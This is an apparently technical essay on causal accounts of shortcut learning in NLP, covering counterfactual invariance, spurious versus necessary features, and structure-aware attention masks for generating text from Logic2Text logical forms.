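Readers vote on whether a review is helpful after reading it, so predicting the votes from the text means predicting an effect from its cause, which is called *causal* prediction. When a reviewer chooses a star rating first and then writes the text to explain it, predicting the rating from the text is *anti-causal*. In both causal graphs, confounding or selection can also make the label correlate with tone or genre.

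*Causal Machine Learning* (2022) uses the order of data collection to determine the causal direction between text and label. If the text existed first and someone then labelled it, the text is the cause. By this criterion, the inference dataset MNLI is anti-causal, because its workers were given a label such as "contradiction" and wrote a sentence to fit it. Many of them used "not" to write contradictions, so negation came to predict that label.

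The direction isn't always clear. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, calls the distinction "somewhat vexed" because a reviewer may start from the rating while an annotator starts from the text. *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (2021) recommends that dataset makers record the causal direction, and *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) repeats the advice. Both also suggest giving translation models the direction as a prefix on each training example.

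### A shortcut in numbers

A small anti-causal example shows why training produces shortcuts from such data. Suppose there are two equally common classes, and each text has some real content and may carry an irrelevant formatting mark. The content of one text gives log-odds of 1 in favour of class 1. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), so this corresponds to a probability of 0.73. The text also carries the mark, which occurs in 90% of class 0 and 10% of class 1. If content and mark are independent within each class, their log-odds add up:

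$$1 + \ln\frac{0.1}{0.9} = 1 - 2.20 = -1.20.$$

This corresponds to a probability of 0.23 for class 1, so a model that fits the data perfectly chooses class 0 even though the content favours class 1. Without the mark, the same content would get log-odds of 3.20 and a probability of 0.96.

The prediction of 0.23 is accurate for the training data. About 23 of every 100 training texts with this content and the mark belong to class 1, and a larger sample would show about the same proportion. The prediction is wrong on data where the mark is unrelated to the class, because the correct probability there is 0.73.

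If the content of every text contributes either plus or minus 1, the mark always outweighs it. The model's choice then depends on the mark alone, so its accuracy is 90% in training, 50% where the mark is unrelated to the class, and 10% where the association is reversed. A model that used only the content would be 73% accurate in all three cases.

### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch and colleagues turn the wish for such a model into a definition. Let X(z) be the text that would have existed if Z had been z, with everything else unchanged. A predictor f is *counterfactually invariant* to Z if

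$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z'.$$

In the numerical example, the fitted model gives 0.23 with the mark and 0.96 without it, so it is not invariant. The content-only model gives 0.73 in both cases.

Checking the definition directly requires both versions of each text, but ordinary data contain only one. Theorem 3.2 of Veitch and colleagues gives independence conditions that an invariant predictor must satisfy in ordinary data. Here ⊥ means "is independent of", and | means "among examples with the same".

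| Causal structure | What an invariant predictor must satisfy |
|---|---|
| Label causes text | $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$ |
| Text causes label, with possible confounding but no selection | $f(X) \perp Z$ |
| Text causes label, with possible selection but no confounding, and Z has no real effect on Y through the text | $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$ |

An invariant predictor can use only the part of the text that Z doesn't affect. When the label causes the text, that part is related to Z only through the label. If Z is genre and horror films in the data have higher ratings than comedies, even an invariant predictor will correctly predict higher ratings for horror on average. The difference has to disappear only among films with the same rating.

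When the text causes the label and confounding links the label with Z, the relevant part of the text is independent of Z. An invariant predictor of helpfulness must therefore give positive and negative reviews the same predictions on average. Comparing only reviews with the same number of votes would create a difference in predictions. For example, if readers of clothing reviews vote less readily than readers of book reviews, a negative clothing review with many votes was probably better written than a positive book review with as many.

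Selection reverses this again. If a dataset keeps reviews according to their votes and tone, good writing and tone become associated among the remaining reviews. Comparing reviews with the same votes removes this association.

Choosing the wrong condition can do harm, since Veitch and colleagues penalise violations of these independences during training. The content-only model above predicts class 1 for about 32% of the texts with the mark and 68% of those without it, because most marked texts belong to class 0. Within each class, the mark makes no difference to its predictions. A developer who required equal rates overall would penalise this model even though it avoids the shortcut.

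Veitch and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, the invariant predictor with the smallest error on one dataset also has the smallest error among invariant predictors on another. If the label causes the text, it is enough that the two datasets share a causal graph and the same proportion of each label, and differ only in their confounding or selection. If the text causes the label, the result needs further assumptions. With confounding, for instance, the content and the confounder must contribute separately to the label, because otherwise the relationship between content and label could differ between the two datasets.

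The best invariant predictor isn't always the best predictor. For example, an enthusiastic reviewer may write in more detail, which readers find helpful. A predictor that is invariant to enthusiasm has to ignore that detail, even where using it would improve predictions in every dataset.

### Why independence is not enough

An invariant predictor must satisfy the independence condition for its causal graph, but satisfying that condition does not guarantee invariance. Veitch and colleagues explain that independence concerns averages over many examples, while invariance must hold for each example.

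A predictor's answers can be independent of the mark, both overall and within each class, even when adding the mark to any text reverses the answer. One example is a predictor that answers "yes" when a text either carries the mark or has an even number of words, but not both. If half of all texts have an even number of words, regardless of class or mark, this predictor answers "yes" half the time with the mark and half the time without it.

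Fawkes and Evans (2023) prove in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* that this problem is general. Independences, no matter how many hold, imply nothing about how often a yes-or-no prediction would stay the same if Z changed. The paper also shows that, for almost all causal models with discrete variables, only functions of variables unaffected by Z are exactly invariant. If Z affects every variable, an invariant predictor therefore has to give the same answer for every input.

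Exact invariance allows no exceptions, so a predictor that falls short of it could still be very useful if its answer rarely changes. Even so, passing an independence test can't replace editing the inputs and checking whether the answer changes.

### Features that a model needs

A model should be invariant only to features that are irrelevant to the label. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, argue that many features researchers call spurious are relevant. Replacing "Spielberg" with another director doesn't change the sentiment of "Spielberg's new film is brilliant". But the hypothesis "The differential will not grow" contradicts a premise stating that the differential compounds to a hefty sum over time, and a reader needs the word "not" to recognize this.

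They separate these cases with two probabilities from causal inference. For a feature x, a label y and the rest of the text c, the *probability of necessity* is

$$\text{PN} = P(\text{label without } x \neq y \mid x, c, y).$$

It starts from a text that has both the feature and the label, and gives the probability that replacing the feature would change the label. The *probability of sufficiency* is

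$$\text{PS} = P(\text{label with } x = y \mid \text{not } x, c, \text{not } y).$$

The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the probability that adding a feature to a text with neither the feature nor the label would produce the label. Both PS and the probability of necessity depend on the surrounding text, so Joshi and colleagues average them over contexts. "Spielberg" has low necessity and low sufficiency. "Not" has high necessity but low sufficiency for contradiction, since adding it doesn't turn most sentences into contradictions. They define a feature's spuriousness as 1 − PS. They acknowledge that, taken strictly, this definition makes nearly every word somewhat spurious, and suggest treating features with high sufficiency as acceptable.

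The distinction affects how well *debiasing* methods work, which are meant to stop a model from using a spurious feature. Using RoBERTa-large on MNLI, Joshi and colleagues compared an irrelevant feature, a "!!" that they added to hypotheses, with word overlap between premise and hypothesis. They class overlap as necessary because replacing a shared word usually breaks an entailment.

They first balanced the data so that neither feature predicted the label. Then they trained a model only on texts with a feature and tested it on texts without it, and the other way round. Accuracy was about the same in both groups for "!!" but varied a lot for overlap, where a model trained on high-overlap pairs did badly on low-overlap ones, especially entailments. A likely reason is that high-overlap and low-overlap pairs require different knowledge, which balancing the data doesn't teach. Seeing that "the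 whole week" entails "the entire week" requires knowing a synonym, whereas getting from "the northern part of Canada" to "a cold place" requires knowing some geography.

They also tried deleting each feature from the model's internal representation. Their method repeatedly finds a direction from which a simple classifier can predict the feature and removes that direction. Removing most of the overlap feature took about 300 rounds, and by then task accuracy had dropped sharply, whereas removing "!!" had little effect on accuracy.

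A planted pair of exclamation marks differs from word overlap in many ways besides being unnecessary, so comparing the two proves little on its own. Joshi and colleagues controlled for these differences in a synthetic experiment, training small networks on sequences of ten symbols. In one task, the label was 1 if the first two symbols matched, and the symbol "2" was irrelevant. In the other, the presence of a "2" reversed the label. As they weakened the correlation between "2" and the label, the irrelevant "2" became harder to detect in the network's representation, while the necessary "2" remained easy to detect even at zero correlation. Detecting a feature in a model's representation therefore does not prove that the model uses it as a shortcut.

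Necessary features are also harder to test. Changing the feature can change the correct answer, so testers have to keep the feature and change its surroundings, which introduces new difficulties. Joshi and colleagues measured accuracy on high-overlap pairs without entailment. On pairs from MNLI, BERT-base scored 82.5% and RoBERTa-large 93.6%. On pairs from HANS, the test set built to detect the overlap shortcut, they scored 12.9% and 56.2%. HANS uses constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as "the senators were helped by the managers", so its scores reflect unfamiliar grammar as well as the shortcut.

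Headers in a logical form are necessary features in this sense. If `argmax` applies to "date" instead of "attendance", the sentence has to change, so a model should not be invariant to that header. But the noun that goes with "highest" should not depend on a header elsewhere in the form.

### Is every single-word correlation spurious?

Gardner and colleagues take a much stricter view. They argue that in a language-understanding task, no single word should carry any information about the label, so every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. "Amazing" is more common in positive reviews, but a competent reader knows it can also occur in negative ones and looks at the whole sentence. They call a task a *competency problem* if every label is equally likely given any single feature.

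This gives a simple statistical test. If a word occurs n times and a share p̂ of those examples has a particular label, then

$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1 - p_0)/n}},$$

where p₀ is the share expected without any correlation. With three labels, p₀ is one third. A word that goes with one label 40% of the time has a z of only 0.8 if it occurs 30 times, but 24.5 if it occurs 30,000 times. The test can therefore detect small imbalances in common words, which earlier searches for extreme associations had missed. Gardner and colleagues applied it to 28,000 words in SNLI, another inference dataset, and found a very large number of violations. Even "for" and "to" were associated with the "neutral" label.

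To test whether models pick up these imbalances, they gave a fine-tuned model single words as input. On SNLI, words with a high z raised the probability of their associated label by 7.9 to 14.7 percentage points compared with words with a low z. On RTE, with a different model, the increase was 2.2 points. These results don't show that a word would override the rest of a full sentence. A model that sees only the word "nobody" has no other information, so the label that usually accompanies that word is a sensible guess.

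Eisenstein replies with a toy grammar that produces sentences such as "the pizza turned out to be delicious". Each sentence has a topic, a linking phrase that may be negated, and an adjective. Suppose reviewers like pizza and dislike sushi, so that 90% of the pizza sentences are positive. The word "pizza" is then informative about the sentiment label, but the label is invariant to it, because replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in a given sentence doesn't change the sentiment.

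A word can also affect the label without being correlated with it. Suppose exactly half of the positive sentences and half of the negative ones contain a negation. "Delicious" then occurs equally often in both, as in "was delicious" and "wasn't delicious", so the word alone doesn't predict sentiment. Yet replacing it with "disappointing" reverses the sentiment of every sentence it appears in. A dataset can therefore meet the standard of Gardner and colleagues while each label still depends on single words.

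The toy grammar also shows how rarely a dataset could meet that standard. People normally negate less than half the time, which makes "delicious" or the negation informative even when the writer is unbiased. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) also questions whether balancing can remove spurious correlations, and Joshi and colleagues note that balancing the labels for one feature may unbalance them for another.

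Eisenstein has the better argument about robustness, that is, about which correlations are likely to fail on new data. Reviewers in some town might hate pizza, but they are unlikely to use "amazing" as an insult. Counts of words and labels can't reveal this difference, so someone has to know it already. Gardner and colleagues are partly answering another question. They accept that "amazing" is useful for classifying reviews, and object to using it only when a dataset is supposed to measure understanding.

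One limitation of the causal view, which Eisenstein acknowledges, is that it gives no reason to treat "not" differently from "delicious", since changing either one reverses the sentiment. Yet the discovery that "not" predicts contradiction helped start this research. Correlations with necessary words can also fail on new data, and invariance does not fix them.

### The causal graph of Logic2Text

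Liu and colleagues explain the failures on Logic2Text by confounding. Their graph has three arrows:

```
U → L     preference affects the logical form
U → Y     preference affects the sentence
L → Y     the logical form determines the sentence
```

In the causal graph, L is the linearised logical form, Y is the sentence, and U is what the annotators like to describe. They suppose that people given a table of sports events would rather write about the game with the largest crowd than about the most recent one. This preference opens the *backdoor path* L ← U → Y. A backdoor path is a route between two variables that starts with an arrow into the first. They argue that a model learns the association along this path instead of reading the logical form. Both of their remedies follow from the graph. One adds a node for the tree structure between L and Y, and the other uses counterfactual examples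 to remove the influence of U.

The formal version of the argument has a problem. Liu and colleagues write that the model learns P(Y | U, L, T), with T for the table's caption, when it should learn P(Y | L, T). But the model never observes U, so P(Y | L, T) is exactly what ordinary training estimates. Confounding would instead show up as a difference between observing a logical form and setting it by intervention, which causal inference writes as do(L). Leaving out the caption, the two are

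$$P(Y \mid L) = \sum_u P(Y \mid L, u)\,P(u \mid L),$$

$$P(Y \mid do(L)) = \sum_u P(Y \mid L, u)\,P(u).$$

The two sums differ only in how they weight the annotators' preferences. If the logical form determines the sentence, then P(Y | L, u) is the same for every preference u, and the two sums are equal. Confounding can bias the estimate only if preferences still affect the sentence for a given logical form.

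A writer's preferences probably affect the wording of a description, since one person writes "the highest attendance" and another "the biggest crowd". But a fondness for big crowds seems unlikely to make anyone describe the latest game as the best-attended one, and Chen and colleagues had workers check that each logical form matched its description. A few human sentences still failed to match, so preferences may interfere slightly, but far too little to explain how often GPT-2 fails on LCD.

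In Logic2Text, the best possible predictor for the training data uses the brackets, so a model that relies on "attendance" does worse than it could even on the training distribution. This differs from the formatting mark example, where the best possible predictor for the training data used the mark.

A simpler explanation for the failure is a shortage of examples, since the annotators' preferences make some pairs of operator and header rare. Joshi and colleagues point out that even without confounding, a model can fail to learn how features combine if the combinations are rare or absent. Feder and colleagues address the two problems with separate assumptions for causal inference. One assumption rules out hidden confounders, while another, *positivity*, requires every case to have some chance of receiving each treatment. If every training form containing "attendance" applied `argmax` to it,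 a model couldn't distinguish the shortcut from the correct rule using that data, whether or not the annotators' preferences caused the pairing.

Part of the confounding account still holds if the logical form is split into parts. Let A be the header that `argmax` acts on, W whether "attendance" occurs anywhere in the form, and N the noun that goes with "highest" in the sentence. A determines N, and it also affects W because the header under `argmax` is part of the form. The shortcut therefore comes from a common cause, W ← A → N, and preferences determine how reliable it is by making some values of A more common than others. But this confounder is in the input, and once a model has read it correctly, W adds no information about N.

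The arrow L → Y, from logical form to sentence, is also questionable. Chen and colleagues collected the sentences before the logical forms, so by the order of collection the sentence causes the form, and generating sentences from forms is anti-causal prediction. *Improving Logical-Level Natural Language Generation with Topic-Conditioned Data Augmentation* trains a model on the same pairs to generate forms from sentences, which is the causal direction. With the arrow reversed, the graph becomes U → Y → L, and there is no backdoor path because preferences (U) affect the logical form only through the sentence.

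Liu and colleagues could answer that their arrow describes the task, in which a user supplies a form and the sentence has to follow from it. Eisenstein names table-to-text generation as a task with an obvious direction. The arrow fairly describes how people would use the model, but confounding concerns how the training data arose. One could also draw the fact that the worker had in mind as a common cause of the sentence and the form. But the form states that fact, so holding the form fixed would block this path too.

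Enlarging the training set while keeping the proportion of rare operator-header pairs constant could show whether a model's errors come from confounding or from too few examples. If the proportions are at fault, as with the formatting mark, the errors should persist however large the set becomes, whereas a model that has seen too few rare pairs should improve as their number grows. Training on counterfactual examples can't distinguish the two causes, because it both supplies the missing pairs and breaks the correlation.

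## Building the tree structure of a logical form into the model

The first remedy changes the model rather than the training data. Liu and colleagues use a parser to match the brackets in advance, so the model doesn't have to. They then use an attention mask to keep each token of the logical form from attending to unrelated parts of the tree.

They call the result a structure-aware encoder. An *encoder* turns the input into vectors, and a *decoder* uses those vectors to generate the output. T5 has separate layers for encoding and decoding, while GPT-2 uses the same layers for both.

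### From string to mask

The method has four steps:

1. Parse the linearised logical form into a graph with one node for each token.
2. Connect each operator with its arguments. An operator and a header get an edge if the header stands directly inside the operator's brackets, and not inside a smaller pair of brackets within them.
3. Fill in the mask M. The entry M_ij is 1 if an edge connects tokens i and j, and 0 if not.
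4. In every layer of the network, multiply the table of attention values A by M, entry by entry, and apply softmax:

$$\hat{A} = \text{softmax}(M \odot A).$$

Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides the results by their total.

Take the part of the hockey expression that finds the best-attended game and looks up its date:

`hop { argmax { all_rows ; attendance } ; date }`

Here "attendance" stands directly inside the brackets of `argmax`, so the two get an edge. "Date" gets an edge to `hop` but none to `argmax`. Liu and colleagues print the row of M for `argmax` as (0,0,1,1,1,1,1,0,0,0). When the row is lined up with the string, the ones fall on `argmax`, its opening bracket, `all_rows`, the semicolon and "attendance", and the zeros for `hop` and "date" mean that `argmax` can use only its own clause. The row has ten entries although the string has eleven tokens, and the missing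 entry presumably belongs to a closing bracket.

The appendix of the same paper gives a slightly different rule. There, each token may also draw on its parent, the operator directly above it in the tree, so `argmax` can use `hop`. Under that rule, the mask for the five names looks like this, if every token may also draw on itself:

| Token | `hop` | `argmax` | `all_rows` | attendance | date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
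| `hop` | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| `argmax` | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| `all_rows` | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| attendance | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| date | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Both versions block the connection between `argmax` and "date". Whether `argmax` can use `hop` determines how far information can travel in a network with several layers.

### Multiplying by zero does not block a token

A mask only blocks a token if it reduces the token's weight to zero, and the printed formula doesn't do that. Suppose a token has scores of 2, 1 and 3 for three other tokens, and the mask is supposed to block the third:

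| | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight without a mask | 24.5% | 9.0% | 66.5% |
| Weight after multiplying the third score by 0 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| Weight after setting the third score to minus infinity | 73.1% | 26.9% | 0% |

The third token keeps 9% of the attention because e⁰ is 1. If its score had been −3, multiplying by zero would have raised its weight from 0.5% to 9%. These leftover weights add up. The full hockey expression has 19 tokens if each word, number and punctuation mark counts as one. If `argmax` gives a score of 2 to each of the five tokens it may use, the other 14 still get about 27% of its attention in total.

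The paper describes A only as the original attention values, which could also mean the weights after an ordinary softmax. The formula would then apply softmax twice, and the third token in the example would get about 30% of the attention. Under either reading, the formula does not support the claim that the model "will not be able to learn the association" between `argmax` and "date".

The most likely explanation is loose notation for the usual method, which sets blocked scores to minus infinity, but the paper alone is not enough to confirm this. Liu and colleagues have released their code on GitHub, where readers can check which method produced the results.

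How a mask is implemented can matter a great deal. Shao and Nakashole (2024), in *On Linearizing Structured Data in Encoder-Decoder Language Models*, studied a T5 model that translates questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. They tested two ways of blocking the encoder's attention from table and column names to the words of the question. Without blocking, 66.9% of the queries matched the reference. Setting the unwanted weights to zero after softmax, and leaving the other weights as they were, lowered this to 51.5%. Setting the scores to minus infinity before softmax lowered it to 22.3%. Neither method is the printed formula, and they applied both after training, whereas Liu and colleagues trained with the mask in place. A model can adapt to a mask during training, so the gap between implementations should be smaller in Liu and colleagues' model.

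### Routes around the mask

Even a mask that works perfectly in one layer can leak across several, because a token passes on whatever it has already received.

In T5's encoder, information can flow in both directions along the string. Under the rule in the appendix, `hop` attends to "date" in the first layer, `argmax` attends to `hop` in the second, and "attendance" can attend to `argmax` in the third, so information about "date" can reach "attendance" within three layers. Even the smallest version of T5 has six encoder layers, so the mask slows this mixing but doesn't prevent it. Under the stricter rule in the main text, each token could attend only to its own clause, so information would travel only up the tree and nothing about "date" would reach `argmax`.

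GPT-2 behaves differently because it already blocks all later tokens, and an operator always comes before its arguments. Under the stricter rule, `argmax` couldn't use "attendance", which comes later, and "attendance" couldn't use `argmax`, which lies outside its clause. The two could never combine within the logical form, so GPT-2 needs the rule from the appendix. Under that rule, "attendance" draws on `argmax`, which draws on `hop`, while "date" draws only on `hop`. Each header ends up with information about only the operators above it, which is exactly the information a model needs to write the sentence. Adding layers doesn't change this, provided that the brackets and semicolons don't carry information between clauses.

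This difference may help explain why the mask alone raised GPT-2's BLEC* score on LCD but slightly lowered T5's. However, T5 had also learned from nested program code, so it may have had less to gain from the mask.

The decoder can get around the mask more directly in both models, because it can draw on the whole logical form when it writes a word. Liu and colleagues plot the attention after the word "highest" in the Scottish League Cup example, and it covers both "score", the right header, and "attendance". Their improved model attended most to "score" and wrote that "the attendance with the highest score is 5032", which is clumsy but has the right header after "highest". That model was also trained on counterfactual examples, so the improvement can't be credited to the mask.

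A decoder that has learned to write "the highest attendance" whenever both words are present can therefore still do so. The mask makes a better rule easier to follow, because each header's vector now encodes more clearly which operator the header belongs to.

### The front-door criterion

In the causal graph of Liu and colleagues, the mask corresponds to a node Z that represents the tree structure. Adding Z replaces the arrow L → Y with the path L → Z → Y, but the backdoor path L ← U → Y stays open because both of its arrows remain.

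There is, however, a well-known case in which a variable between cause and effect does make it possible to remove confounding. Judea Pearl, who developed much of the theory of causal graphs, called the conditions for it the *front-door criterion*. A variable Z meets the criterion for the effect of L on Y if:

- every directed path from L to Y goes through Z,
- no backdoor path from L to Z is open, and
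- L blocks every backdoor path from Z to Y.

The effect of setting L to a value l is then

$$P(y \mid do(l)) = \sum_z P(z \mid l) \sum_{l'} P(y \mid l', z)\,P(l').$$

The formula first asks how L changes Z, and then how Z changes Y when L is held fixed. The usual illustration is smoking, which leaves tar in the lungs, which causes cancer, while some hidden factor influences both smoking and cancer. In an invented population, half the people smoke, and 90% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers have tar in their lungs. The cancer rates are:

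| | Tar | No tar |
|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 40% | 30% |
| Non-smokers | 20% | 10% |

Overall, 39% of smokers and 11% of non-smokers get cancer, a difference of 28 percentage points. The formula finds the effect of tar by averaging each column over smokers and non-smokers, which gives 30% with tar and 20% without. If everyone smoked, the rate would be 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 20% = 29%. If nobody did, it would be 21%. Smoking therefore causes eight of the 28 points, and the hidden factor accounts for the other 20.

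The calculation depends on smokers without tar and non-smokers with it. If every smoker had tar and no non-smoker did, two of the four cells would be empty, and nobody could separate the effect of tar from that of the hidden factor.

In Logic2Text, the graph with Z satisfies all three conditions, but the formula can't be applied. A parser computes the tree from the string, and the tree determines the string, so each tree z occurs with only one string l. The formula requires P(y | l′, z) for other strings l′ with the same tree. No such strings exist, so more data wouldn't help.

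Training with the mask doesn't apply the front-door formula, because the training objective stays the same. Since Z is a function of L, P(Y | L, Z) equals P(Y | L), so the best possible predictor for the training data is the same with or without Z. The mask can still change which predictor training finds.

The mask is therefore best understood as an *inductive bias*, a feature of a model's design that makes some rules easier to learn than others. This claims less than saying the mask removes confounding, but it arguably fits the problem better. If GPT-2 fails on LCD mainly because matching brackets is hard to learn from a few thousand examples, it makes sense to encode the matches in the mask.

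A good control would be a mask built from the wrong tree, with the same number of connections blocked at random. If this mask helped as much, the benefit would come from restricting attention in general rather than from the tree's structure.

### Adding information instead of blocking it

A mask is the harshest way to give a model the structure, because it removes connections completely. Shin (2019), in *Encoding Database Schemas with Relation-Aware Self-Attention for Text-to-SQL Parsers*, keeps them all and labels them. The task is the reverse of Logic2Text, since the model reads a question and a description of a database and writes a query. In Shin's *relation-aware attention*, the score between elements i and j is

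$$e_{ij} = \frac{x_i W_Q\,(x_j W_K + r_{ij})^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}},$$

where x_i and x_j are the vectors of the two elements, W_Q and W_K turn them into a query and a key, and d_k is the length of a key. The new part is r_ij, a learned vector for the relation between the two elements. One such vector means that two columns belong to the same table, for instance. There are 25 relation types, and each also adds a vector to the value that j passes on.

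On Spider, a set of questions about databases that don't appear in training, Shin's model got 42.94% of the development queries exactly right. With the same attention layers but no relation types, it got 30.37%. The relations also don't depend on the order in which the database lists its columns, so the model can't use that order as a shortcut. But the model used pre-trained word vectors rather than a pre-trained language model, so later models might gain less from relation types.

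*RAT-SQL* (2019) uses the same kind of attention to link the words of the question to tables and columns. It describes the design as combining "hard" relations, which come from the database, with "soft" ones, which the model infers.

For a logical form, one vector could mark an operator's own arguments and another could mark tokens without a direct link to it. The second vector would show that "date" doesn't belong to `argmax`, but the model could still use both words. This is safer than a mask if the tree leaves out something useful, but the model could also learn to ignore the vectors. If a shortcut already predicts most training sentences, little training error remains to push the model towards using the vectors.

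### Encoding a query as a graph

*SQL-to-Text Generation with Graph-to-Sequence Model* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2018), like Logic2Text, goes from a formal expression to a sentence. It turns each SQL query into a graph whose nodes are column names, conditions and operators such as AND. The encoder repeatedly updates each node's vector with information from its neighbours, using separate summaries for the nodes it points to and the nodes that point to it. A decoder then generates the sentence from all the node vectors and a summary of the whole graph.

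They compared this with a model that read the query as a flat sequence and one that read it as a tree. Three native English speakers rated samples of the output on WikiSQL, a large set of queries with matching questions:

| Model | Correct interpretations | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Flat sequence | 62.1% | 20.91 |
| Flat sequence, able to copy words | 64.5% | 24.12 |
| Tree | 66.8% | 26.67 |
| Graph | 79.2% | 38.97 |

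The biggest improvement came with complicated queries. For a query that counted players with conditions on starter, touchdowns and position, the flat model's question mentioned only the position, while the graph model's included all three conditions.

The tree model did little better than the copying model, so structure alone is evidently not enough. Xu and colleagues suggest this is because the tree's nodes received information only from below, whereas the graph's nodes also received it from above. The two versions of Liu and colleagues' mask differ in much the same way. In the main text, `argmax` receives information only from below, but in the appendix it also receives it from `hop`.

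Their results also give a reason to doubt that distant tokens should be kept apart. Performance improved as information travelled further through the graph, up to six steps, which was the average distance from a node to the node furthest from it in the most complicated queries. They concluded that every node should be able to receive information from every other. A model may therefore need to combine distant parts of an expression, even though some of those combinations are shortcuts. However, none of these models was pre-trained like GPT-2 or T5, and nobody tested them on counterfactual queries.

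### Building a tree in the output

When the output is a formal expression, a decoder can build its syntax tree node by node. *ASTormer* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) does this for SQL. At each step, the model chooses a grammar rule, table, column or word to fill in an unfinished node, given the node's type, its depth and the rule that created it.

The model also receives the node's relation to each earlier node. Cao and colleagues describe this relation with two numbers, the distances from the two nodes up to their lowest common ancestor, which can be one of the nodes itself. In the logical form for the best-attended game, the numbers are (0, 1) for `argmax` and "attendance", since "attendance" is one step below `argmax`, and (1, 1) for `argmax` and "date", which are both one step below `hop`. The numbers thus distinguish an argument from a neighbour without blocking either.

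On Spider, the full decoder scored 71.4%. It scored 68.2% without the structural features, and 69.4% with ordinary word distances in place of tree distances. A decoder that wrote the query as a flat string scored 69.7%, only 1.7 points below the full decoder and higher than the tree decoder without structural features. All these figures come from a small pre-trained model, and Cao and colleagues did not study ChatGPT or other large models.

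This approach doesn't directly apply to Logic2Text, where the output is an ordinary sentence, but a model could use the same distances to encode the logical form in the input.

### Rewriting the input: SNOWBALL

A simpler option is to leave the network unchanged and write the logical form in language closer to the English it was pre-trained on. Shu and colleagues did this in SNOWBALL, which scored ten points higher than T5 on BLEC* on the LCD dataset. They replace operators with ordinary phrases from a hand-made dictionary and add parentheses to show the structure. A request for the highest percentage in a table, for example, becomes "(the maximum of (percentage))". The aim is to make use of what BART, the pre-trained model behind SNOWBALL, has already learned about English. The shared wording also lets one model learn from both SQL queries and logical forms.

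The rest of SNOWBALL is a training loop. A generator writes sentences for altered logical forms, and an evaluator selects the reliable pairs of form and sentence. An alteration can, for example, change an operator or a number, or swap two names. The evaluator learns to accept the new pairs and reject mismatches, such as an altered form with the original sentence. In each round, the selected pairs train the generator, and the generator's new sentences then train the evaluator.

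A weakness is that the generator writes its own training sentences. If it has learned to write "the highest attendance" from a shortcut, it may also do so for the altered forms, and the evaluator may not detect the error because it is trained on the same sentences.

On the standard Logic2Text test set, the loop made little difference. For the smaller version of BART, the BLEC score started at 87.9 and stayed between 86.1 and 88.6 over five rounds. Human judges accepted 83% of its sentences before the loop and 85% after four rounds. For the larger version, acceptance fell from 86% to 78%. Each acceptance rate is based on only about 80 sentences, so both changes are weak evidence of a real difference.

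Shu and colleagues did not test the rewritten input separately from the loop, so SNOWBALL's lead on LCD could come from the altered logical forms, the plainer wording, the parentheses or BART. Parentheses alone are unlikely to explain it, because the forms given to GPT-2 and T5 also have brackets.

### How much structure models recover from flat strings

All these methods assume that a language model has trouble with flat strings. Shao and Nakashole tested how much of the structure T5 recovers without help. The version they studied reads a question followed by a flat list of tables and columns. Its developers had adapted it to SQL by training only a few extra vectors in each attention module.

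Shao and Nakashole first trained a simple classifier to predict the relation between two items from the encoder's vectors for them, using relation types like Shin's. The classifier was right 81.1% of the time with vectors from the encoder trained on SQL, 79.3% with vectors from a T5 that had never trained on SQL, and 28.4% with vectors from a T5 with random parameters. Ordinary pre-training therefore gives a model much of the information about structure, and training on SQL adds little. However, some of these relations are easy to predict, such as whether a word in the question is the same as a table's name, and deeply nested brackets are probably harder.

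A classifier can find information that the model itself doesn't use, so they also tested the model directly by replacing some of the encoder's final vectors with zeros when the model was about to write a column name. Removing the vectors of every table and column except the right column left the model's average confidence in the right name at 98%. Removing only the right column's vector reduced it to 52%. Each vector evidently contains mostly information about its own column. If the same holds for logical forms, the vector for "attendance" contains little information about whether it belongs to `argmax` or `hop`, and the decoder needs another source for that information, which the mask is meant to provide.

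In their experiment most relevant to the mask, they blocked attention to the question. When they set the attention weights from the database names to the question to zero in the encoder, the model still got 91% of column names right. Accuracy was also 91% when they did this in the decoder, but it was 64% when they did it in both. When they instead set the attention scores to minus infinity, accuracy was 69% for the encoder alone, 91% for the decoder alone and 30% for both. The model had learned to connect the question with the database in both places, and each could partly compensate for the loss of the other. A mask that covers only the logical form in the encoder may have the same weakness, because the decoder can still combine `argmax` with the wrong header.

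Shao and Nakashole conclude that the model learned something meaningful rather than mainly spurious correlations. Their results show that it uses structure, but they never tested it on inputs where the structure and a likely shortcut would lead to different answers. A model can use both, and GPT-2's correct sentence about the best-attended hockey game also seemed to show meaningful learning.

### Recent work on structure and shortcuts

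*A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) tests whether several inductive biases help language models learn grammar from limited text. These include a table of tree distances built into attention and pre-training on strings of matched brackets. The paper doesn't test whether they reduce shortcuts, so it bears on the mask only indirectly. Still, pre-training on matched brackets would be an interesting alternative to the mask on Logic2Text, since it doesn't block any attention and trains the skill that GPT-2 seems to lack.

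Structure can also become a shortcut. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) studies models that decide whether a statement can be proved. In its original dataset, the right answer correlated with simple features, such as the number of tokens, and with the shape of the graph connecting the facts and rules. Rebalancing the data weakened both kinds of correlation, although the paper warns that a model might still find more complicated ones.

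The same could happen with logical forms. If most training examples with `argmax` directly under `hop` have sentences containing "highest", even a model that represents the tree perfectly can learn to write "highest" for every such form. It would then be wrong when `argmax` applies to dates and the correct word is "latest". The mask can't prevent this, because it keeps the connection between `hop` and `argmax`. To learn that the rule is wrong, the model would need examples in which the same tree shape requires a different word.

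*SALAD* (2025) puts structure into the training data rather than the network. It pairs each text with a variant that keeps its structural pattern and with a counterfactual version that a large language model writes to have a different label. The model learns to give the original and the variant similar representations and to separate both from the counterfactual.

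## Generating counterfactual training examples automatically

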